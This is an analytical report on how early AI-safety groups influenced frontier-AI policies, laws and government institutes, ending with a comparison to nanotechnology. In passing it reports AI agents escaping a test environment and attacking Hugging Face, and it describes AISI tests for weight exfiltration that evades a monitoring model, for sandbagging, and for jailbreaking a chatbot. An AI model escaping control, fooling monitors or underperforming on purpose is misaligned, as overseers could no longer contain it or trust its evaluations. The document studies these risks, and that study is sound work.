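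It has been hard to test whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0, it explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold.

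### The first policies

Early movers wrote the proposal. ARC Evals credited Paul Christiano with much of its content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

Anthropic published its first policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published the proposal. But ARC Evals had already been consulting others about the idea, and both organizations documented the link at the time. Anthropic's announcement credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and inspiring the company's approach.

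The links to the other labs are less certain. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic says its policy encouraged both companies to adopt "broadly similar frameworks" within a few months, though DeepMind's came eight months after Anthropic's. Anthropic has an interest in this account. The British government had also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, so OpenAI and DeepMind had another reason to write such policies.

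ARC Evals also had connections with governments. When it mentioned consulting "several parties", it referred readers to Anthropic's announcement, a speech by Michelle Donelan (then Britain's technology secretary) and a press release from a California state senator. The senator was almost certainly Scott Wiener, who later wrote California's law. These references show that a lab, a national government and a state legislator were all discussing responsible scaling in the autumn of 2023, though they don't prove who took the idea from whom.

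### Seoul and Brussels

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Amazon, Meta, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai among them, as well as the three labs with early policies. According to the UK government, each framework would explain when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". In the most extreme circumstances, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if its safeguards couldn't keep the risk below that threshold.

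The Seoul commitments therefore kept the halt and extended it to many more companies. They also provided for governments to advise on where to set the thresholds. But each company still chose its own, and nobody could fine it for breaking its promise. The commitments resemble ARC Evals' proposal, and Donelan had earlier shown interest in it, so a connection is likely, though this is an inference. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. The American state laws that followed let developers choose their own thresholds.

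The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code, and one vice-chair was Markus Anderljung of GovAI, a research group that began at FHI. Developers who sign the safety chapter must write a framework, set risk tiers, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The code comes closer to the original condition to pause than any other text governments have adopted, although the developer makes the first judgement.

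GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the AI Act, but they could have influenced only the rules for general-purpose models and the code, which came later. The European Commission proposed the original Act in April 2021, more than two years before the first framework.

### Three state laws

California's first attempt was stricter than the law it eventually passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), Wiener's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required independent audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. For a first offence that caused harm, a developer could have been fined up to 10% of what it spent on computing to train the model. The bill covered models that cost more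 than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine would have been roughly $10 million or more.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. He then appointed a working group to recommend an alternative. Fei-Fei Li, a critic of the safety community's priorities, was one of its three leaders. The group recommended more transparency about companies' safety practices, and Wiener based his next bill on its report.

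Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each developer sets its own capability thresholds, which are separate from these cutoffs. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a framework describing its thresholds and safeguards, and must comply with that framework.

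The law doesn't require a framework to include a pause, but a company that promises one and breaks the promise could be fined up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. The company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore makes voluntary promises enforceable, which also gives companies a reason to promise less.

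Both the legislature and SB 53's sponsors connected the law to the companies' existing policies. In its findings, the legislature declared that major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some weren't reporting enough. In the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the sponsors, the advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, described the requirement to publish and follow safety protocols as "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made".

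Early movers also supported the bill directly. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and Redwood Research endorsed it, as did Anthropic. Labour unions, the California Democratic Party and the University of California also endorsed it, so the early movers were one part of a broad coalition.

The Assembly committee's staff also drew on their research, quoting a textbook by Dan Hendrycks and citing both an Apollo Research study of scheming and *AI 2027*, a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote. For their general account of the risks, the staff relied more on the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, an eminent machine-learning researcher from outside the early nonprofits.

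To win over opponents, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also made companies' risk assessments of internally used models confidential and limited some reporting requirements to incidents that cause actual harm. For example, a company that loses control of a model must report it only if someone is injured or killed, or if the event meets another definition in the law. As far as is known, the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 injured nobody.

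The final law also replaced a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" with a broader one of "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. Anthropic uses the same term for existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document. The legislature thus included several of the dangers that concerned the early movers, but set the threshold for harm far below human extinction.

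Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, in a version that banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended act instead follows California in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the definitions of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois virtually identical.

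The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Legislators acknowledged the California and New York laws as models in Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Illinois also added annual independent audits from January 2028, much like those California had removed. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification. But the auditors check compliance with the law and the developer's own framework, so a company with undemanding thresholds could still pass.

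| Text | If safeguards fall short | Link to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals proposal, September 2023 | Pause, with an exception if rivals are reckless | Acknowledges others with similar ideas |
| Anthropic's first policy, September 2023 | Pause | Documented: credits ARC Evals |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Don't develop or deploy, in extreme cases | Inferred from wording and contacts |
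| EU code, July 2025 | Don't proceed unless risks are acceptable | Partly documented through its drafters |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Follow the developer's own framework | Documented in the law's findings |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Follow the developer's own framework | Inferred from near-identical definitions |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Follow the developer's own framework, with audits | Documented by legislators |

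Some of the clearest copying in this history is among states, but it adds little evidence that the early movers were persuasive. Once California had a law, legislators elsewhere could copy it without knowing or caring where the idea came from. In the urn model, these copies would be extra balls of a colour that was already common.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company loosened other parts of the policy before dropping this commitment. In October 2024 it stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, an ability that ARC Evals specialised in testing for. It also extended the interval between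 rounds of tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what other companies do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could greatly accelerate work such as AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet show that it has contained the risk. It will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong protections and it can't match them. It makes no such promise if a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

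ARC Evals had anticipated the same problem. Its proposal allowed a developer to continue if reckless rivals posed an unacceptable risk and the developer had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Version 3.0 keeps some of this. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with competitors, its board and trust must approve the decision, and it must describe its efforts to get governments to act.

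Anthropic therefore didn't entirely abandon the original idea. The important change is that ARC Evals made pausing the default, whereas version 3.0 requires a delay only under particular conditions. Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the tests were ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company couldn't provide the strongest safeguards alone. Ambiguous tests are a problem for any threshold policy, because a company can't reliably stop at a threshold if its tests don't show when it has crossed it.

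According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. He asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, and in November it delayed training. A company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders then can't know in advance what would make it pause.

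### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI's thresholds had a clearer effect in 2026. The company rates the most serious abilities as High or Critical. In August it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on the model where that work didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities. The version for general use refuses advanced cyber requests.

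After a model reached a level that OpenAI had defined in advance, the company interrupted its own work and withheld something customers would probably have paid for. This is better evidence of influence than another published framework would be. But the agents' attack on Hugging Face had just given OpenAI other reasons to be careful, and it might have limited access to a powerful hacking tool even without a formal threshold.

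The threshold also didn't stop the release, which began two days after the announcement. OpenAI's original framework let the company continue developing a model only if it rated High or below with safeguards in place. In 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its own policy, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections.

### Older models of regulation

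A sceptic could accept all these dates and still give the early movers little credit, because matching precautions to levels of danger is an old idea. Laboratories that handle pathogens use four biosafety levels, each with stricter containment than the last, and Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on them. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate, and Anthropic acknowledges that these inspired its 2024 revision.

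Much of SB 53 also resembles ordinary regulation, including its incident reports and whistleblower protections, which many industries already have. California's working group justified disclosure by pointing to tobacco companies, which had hidden their knowledge that smoking causes cancer. The bill's sponsors traced some of the required contents of a framework to Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index. The Assembly committee named SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report as the bill's inspirations. The committee's list did not include ARC Evals or any company's policy.

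Older models of risk management explain the form of these laws better than their content. When the European Commission drafted the AI Act in 2021, before any lab had a threshold policy, it sorted AI systems mainly by their use, such as hiring or policing. Newsom's veto message favoured a similar approach. Yet the law he signed a year later requires developers to assess what a model can do, including whether it could escape their control. Ordinary risk management might well have led California to require incident reports and disclosure, but it is a less convincing source for the concern about losing control of a model, which had long preoccupied people at MIRI and FHI.

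## Did governments adopt the early movers' priorities and keep them?

Early movers had the most influence over whom governments hired and what they tested, especially in Britain. Government decisions were harder to influence, because ministers and presidents have mostly responded to more immediate concerns than the early movers' arguments.

### Britain's recruits

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just argued in the Financial Times for slowing the "race to God-like AI". That July, a potential recruit told Hogarth he was unlikely ever to hire "someone like Geoffrey Irving". By the autumn Hogarth had hired Irving, whom the UK government's report on the taskforce calls an "AGI safety pioneer". Jade Leung, another senior recruit, had helped found GovAI before joining OpenAI, according to GovAI's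 *Jade Leung*.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", language that MIRI or FHI could have used. But the declaration also covered fairness, bias and privacy, and it was not binding.

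The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified the new body by arguing that developers tested their own models to no common standard, and that only a government could run tests that required secret knowledge about national security. Defence officials could have accepted both arguments without knowing Bostrom's work, which probably helped the institute survive a change of government in 2024.

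By early 2025 the institute, known as AISI, listed six leaders. Irving and Leung had spent much of their careers among the early movers. The other four were a civil servant, two Oxford professors and Hogarth. Irving was a research director and Leung was chief technology officer, so their say over the institute's scientific work was greater than their one-third share of the leadership.

Their hold on the top jobs has since weakened. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, replaced the founding director in 2025. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and technology entrepreneur who had helped set up the institute, took over from Beaumont in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September for personal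 reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Coefficient Giving names Irving as the leader of Resolution, so the institute may soon have neither him nor Leung in a full-time post.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" in the institute's name with "Security". techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes a stronger focus on security risks, including those that affect national security. Three days before the name change, US Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and many observers thought Britain was adjusting to Washington's position. Hogarth replied that the institute had concentrated on security from the start.

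The research agenda the institute published that May is a good test of what changed. The table compares its eleven parts with the topics early movers worked on before 2023.

| Part of the agenda | Main concern | An early-mover topic? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | AI help with hacking | Shared with security agencies |
| Dual-use science | Chemical and biological dangers | Shared with defence and public health |
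| Criminal misuse | Fraud and other crime | No |
| Autonomous systems | Self-copying, deception, escape from oversight | Yes |
| Societal resilience | Overreliance, jobs, infrastructure | No |
| Human influence | Persuasion and emotional dependence | Shared with psychology |
| Science of evaluations | Reliable measurement | Shared with machine learning |
| Capabilities post-training | Bringing out a model's full abilities | Shared with machine learning |
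| Safeguard analysis | Attacks on a model's defences | Mostly computer security |
| Control | Containing a model that may be trying to cause harm | Yes |
| Alignment | Honesty in systems more capable than people | Yes |

By this rough sorting, three parts clearly come from the early movers, five are shared and three come from elsewhere. The agenda doesn't give a budget for each part, so we can't tell from the count where most of the money goes.

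The details of the three early-mover parts are more informative than the count. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes 50 tasks that measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system has to smuggle out a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without alerting a second model monitoring it. Researchers also planned to test for sandbagging, in which a model hides an ability by deliberately doing badly. For example, a model might misbehave so rarely that a short series of tests would miss it, or wait until the date suggested that testing had finished.

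The alignment team planned to build on Irving's debate method. One obstacle is that a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument whose flaw takes an honest debater far too long to find. Formally, the argument takes polynomial time to write and exponential time to refute. Solving this problem is now a stated aim of a British government institute, and it is hard to imagine that happening if Irving had not worked there.

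The day after the agenda appeared, AISI's alignment team explained its part on the forum LessWrong. AISI wrote that no known technical measures are reliable for systems beyond AGI. It planned to break alignment into well-defined questions that specialists in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, could answer, so the Alignment Project, its research fund, groups questions by discipline. In terms of the accounting model, AISI is trying to raise p, the share of newcomers' effort that follows the early direction, by giving outsiders the early movers' problems and letting them use their own methods.

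The change of name therefore did not remove the early movers' topics. When Hogarth launched a research fund some time later, he still described alignment and human oversight as "2 of the key open questions in technical AI safety" in a statement published by the UK government. The AI ethics field's topics were most at risk from the change. The agenda has no section on bias or discrimination, though it covers jobs, crime and emotional dependence on chatbots, and the institute was exploring ways to combat child sexual abuse material.

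The institute's best-known work in 2026 concerned misuse more than loss of control. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four institute experts trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When the chatbot refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. In October the AISI home page featured a large study of AI persuasion and a comparison of models' hacking abilities. In the comparison, the best openly downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. However, the institute chooses what to promote on its home page and keeps some of its work secret, so these examples may not be representative.

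### What British ministers decided

The institute tests models only with their developers' consent. Anthropic could decline to submit its latest model in September 2026 because no British law required it to. The institute had gained expertise by hiring early movers and adopting their tests, but it could not compel a company to submit a model.

Ministers started to give the subject more weight that autumn. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the institute's extra funding in October to the security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

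On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which it could improve itself without human direction. People at MIRI had long worried about this. Burnham said he would put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and he created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants countries to agree on four guardrails. The first is alignment and oversight in plain English: AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in.

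Burnham based his warning on a briefing letter from the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute as saying that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. This is the clearest case in this history of early movers influencing a head of government, because they had helped build the institute that advised him and choose what it studied.

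Recent events had also made him more willing to listen. The week before, a cyberattack apparently assisted by AI had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. He had just spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind. In his announcement, he asked AI companies to be open and to work with the institute, but did not say he would compel them. The only bill he promised was on cybersecurity.

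### The Washington fellowships

In the United States, early movers reached lawmakers' offices before the government had an AI safety institute. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to the summary in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. A fourth fellow had come straight from OpenAI and worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing advanced AI. Others worked in the departments of defence, state and homeland security.

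Many of the placements came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find government posts lasting a year or two. Open Philanthropy was its first funder, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows had a conflict of interest when they worked on policies in which their funder had a stake. Politico's sources feared that a focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from present harms, where rules might restrict the companies sooner. Horizon replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for their views, the Washington Examiner reported in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government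 offices, secured influence*.

Both sides have a point. The arrangement was legal, since a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for staff in government. Five technology companies also spent nearly $69 million lobbying the federal government in 2022. But a funder can influence an office by choosing which kind of expert to pay for, even if it gives its fellows no instructions. Horizon's lack of an ideological test doesn't prevent this, because people who apply for such a fellowship are likely to care about its subjects already.

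The claim that the fellows served the AI companies is weaker. Blumenthal's licensing plan would have restricted those companies, although some opponents thought it would mainly keep out smaller rivals. There is also little sign that concern about long-term risks kept Congress from legislating on present harms. Congress did not pass the licensing plan, but it did pass the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish someone's intimate images without their consent, including images made with AI.

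Fellows may have had more influence through their later careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that everyone who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. That supports the idea that the fellowship recruits people into these careers, but fellows might have chosen them anyway, since people who apply to work in government for a year often want to stay there.

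### The American institute

The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency better known for measurement than for policy. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its director, and in April 2024 Paul Christiano became head of AI safety. Christiano was technically qualified, as a principal author of the method that companies use to train chatbots. But VentureBeat had reported in March that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the agency's objectivity.

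His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major models before and after release. As in Britain, an early mover had a senior post and a say in testing, but the companies took part voluntarily.

The institute was more exposed to politics than its British counterpart. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and Kelly left soon afterwards. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The renamed centre would concentrate on demonstrable dangers such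 as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and would look for weaknesses and hidden influence in foreign models.

Some of the early movers' topics survived even this. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for research on interpretability, control and robustness, and for the centre to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It is unclear how much credit the early movers deserve, because the plan gave the lead on that research to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which had funded work on explaining AI systems since the 2010s. But "control" is hard to trace to anyone other than the safety nonprofits, since Redwood Research had developed it as a research programme only two years earlier.

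### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026 the White House took up the subject, despite its hostility to regulation. That month, according to Axios, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

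Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Trump's post announcing the force presented it as a sequel to the accord (Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*). The force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious groups and operators of critical infrastructure (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). It has 120 days (until about the start of February 2027) to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it will also review how the government learns of AI-related breaches and hacks, and propose improvements that need no new legal powers.

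None of this owes much to early movers directly. Clayton is a corporate lawyer who once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the other leaders Trump named head the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology office and the federal personnel agency. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) links the change of mood in Washington to OpenAI's runaway agents and to voters who fear that AI will take jobs and upend society. Clayton emphasised rivalry with other countries: "The risk of not being first is high." Someone who believes that will see danger in the slower development that many early movers favour as the remedy.

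The accord's provisions for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to deal with them also have an older source in American law, which has required all three for listed companies' accounts since the Enron scandal. Early movers may still have influenced what the companies were ready to sign, since Amodei had proposed outside evaluators for frontier labs less than three weeks before the signing, and early movers had built the organisations best able to do that work.

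Even shared vocabulary is a doubtful sign of influence. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that on the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made the word familiar as a name for minds that far surpass human ones, and as a warning. Technology companies later used it to advertise their ambitions, and Trump more likely got it from them. He uses it for the AI that exists now, in which he wants America to lead.

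Early movers may still have influenced how people interpreted the incidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many officials took it as evidence that AI systems might escape human control, rather than as an ordinary hack, partly because researchers had been predicting something like it for years. This influence is plausible but almost impossible to measure. In Washington, it produced a report deadline and a voluntary pledge.

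### Brussels and the international report

The EU's AI Office opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission, under Lucilla Sioli, a long-serving Commission official. It took much of its form from the bureaucracy around it, as Stinchcombe's argument about founding conditions would suggest. Early movers had more influence as outside advisers than as senior staff. The experts who led work on the EU's code of practice included Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped Hogarth hire for the British taskforce.

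Yoshua Bengio also chaired one of the groups that wrote the code. He is the main link between Brussels and the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel. Britain's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat and says Bengio now sits on the institute's own advisory board.

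The report lists loss of control as one of the ways AI can malfunction, alongside bias and unreliability, and says that experts disagree sharply about how likely it is. It also covers jobs, privacy and damage to the environment. Because it recommends no policies, governments that disagree about regulation could all support it. The early movers' central worry had become an official scientific question, but it was one of many that the report covered.

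Bengio was already eminent when he turned publicly to catastrophic risk in 2023. He took up a concern that early movers had long raised, and governments listened to him partly because he wasn't one of them. Counting the early movers in official posts would miss this kind of influence.

The AI Office's testing also covers this worry. When the office sought outside help with evaluations in 2025, it offered separate contracts for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The British and American bodies lack the powers that the AI Act gives the Commission, which can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover. European lawmakers had their own reasons for granting these powers, since the EU regulates many products in the same way. The early movers' concerns therefore have the most legal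 force in Brussels, where early movers hold few senior posts.

### Quiet work and public support

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, blames the field's weak political position on its own strategy. For years its leaders preferred closed-door meetings with researchers, executives and officials to persuading the public, partly because they feared that attention would set off a race to build superintelligence. The article argues that this left a gap for industry lobbyists and populists to fill. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched in San Francisco against the AI race.

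Polls suggest the public was ready for some kind of campaign. In an NBC News survey, American voters viewed AI less favourably than they viewed ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. But in a 2025 poll, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First therefore wants the safety community to ally itself with people worried about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. If it stays out of ordinary politics, he warns, "its concerns will be left out".

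Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, doubts that such an alliance would serve its purpose. He thinks a movement that takes on everyone's grievances would eventually drop extinction risk, the one cause nobody else would champion. He also worries that a clumsy campaign could deprive the field of its two main assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation.

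Some early movers have changed course anyway. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco march the next month.

The events of that autumn gave each side some support. Voters frightened Washington, as McCoy expected, though mostly over jobs and without much help from the safety community. They got a pledge by companies to police themselves and a task force to keep America ahead, neither of which puts much legal restraint on the development that early movers fear. Leicht can point to Britain, where experts working quietly reached the prime minister without a mass movement behind them. But they did so through an institute that had taken three years to build, and the American one had lost its name, director and mandate within eighteen months of opening. A larger public following might have made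 those changes politically harder.

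## What happened to the founders of other fields when bigger institutions arrived?

Nanotechnology, bioethics, law and economics, and nuclear arms control each had a small group of early American advocates before governments or universities took up the subject on a much larger scale. The founders of nanotechnology lost almost all control of the field. Founders in the other three fields did much better, for different reasons.

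Luke Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017) covers the first three. Muehlhauser, who had moved from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in mid-2016. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but calls the other studies quick and impressionistic, and he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the movement that includes law and economics. His accounts therefore need checking against specialist histories, and the one on nanotechnology contains a mistake.

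Muehlhauser's main conclusion is that the obvious ways to build a field, such as paying for workshops, fellowships and professorships, often work. But a field can grow quickly while its founders lose influence over it.

### Nanotechnology

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" famous. In 1981 he published a technical paper proposing that scientists redesign proteins to make molecule-sized machines, which would then build better machines. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", machines that would place reactive molecules exactly where a designer wanted them and could build almost anything the laws of nature allow.

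One assembler would work far too slowly to make a useful object, so Drexler proposed that assemblers copy themselves. If each makes one copy per round, a single assembler becomes about a million after twenty rounds and about a trillion after forty. Keiper (2003), in *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, retells Drexler's example of a vat of assemblers growing a rocket engine in less than a day. The idea was also frightening, because assemblers that escaped and kept copying themselves might consume all life on Earth, a danger that became known as "gray goo".

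Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in 1986 to promote nanotechnology and prepare for its risks. The institute's members had ties to the early AI safety community. According to the institute's own history, its first blog post, in May 2000, announced a paper by Yudkowsky on building a general AI. Drexler later worked at FHI.

The US government became seriously interested in nanotechnology in the late 1990s. In *Will Small be Beautiful?*, the historian McCray (2005) gives much of the credit to Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation. Roco wanted to rid the field of exaggerated claims and make it a national research priority. In March 1999 he presented the White House with a plan costing about $500 million.

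President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000. His budget proposed raising federal nanotechnology spending from $270 million to $495 million, as two of his former advisers recall in *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Lane and Kalil, 2005). Congress approved less, $422 million according to Lane and Kalil or $465 million according to McCray.

George W. Bush inherited the initiative, and Muehlhauser is wrong to say that he created it in 2003. On 3 December 2003, Bush signed a related act that authorised another $3.7 billion over four years. By then the initiative had been funding research under its own definition of nanotechnology for about three years.

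That definition covered work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size that have new properties because they are so small. Many chemists, materials scientists and chip engineers already did such work. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005) report in *Too Little, Too Late?* that scientific papers with "nano" in the title rose from 378 in 1990 to 23,015 in 2003. They think some of the increase came from scientists relabelling existing research to attract money.

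Foresight had objected to a similarly broad definition of nanotechnology in a British trade journal as early as November 1987, about a year and a half after Drexler's book appeared. Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, argued that the broader meaning had helped create a coalition of researchers and funders, whose leaders then tried to exclude his proposal. He had a stake in the dispute, but a later article in The New Atlantis supports his account, reporting that none of the initiative's research funding had gone to his kind of nanotechnology.

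The initiative's advocates nevertheless borrowed from Drexler to promote it. McCray calls him and his allies the vanguard of the wave that brought government support, and describes how science managers repackaged their visions. In 1998, Lane told Congress about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea McCray traces to Drexler's writings. In the accounting model, p was close to zero, even though the newcomers had adopted Drexler's term and many of his arguments for the field.

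### Was Drexler simply wrong?

Drexler may have lost because his claims were technically doubtful. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who lobbied for the initiative, told Congress in 1999 that Drexler's version would "always remain a fantasy". He later argued that an assembler's fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to manipulate single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosomes that build proteins.

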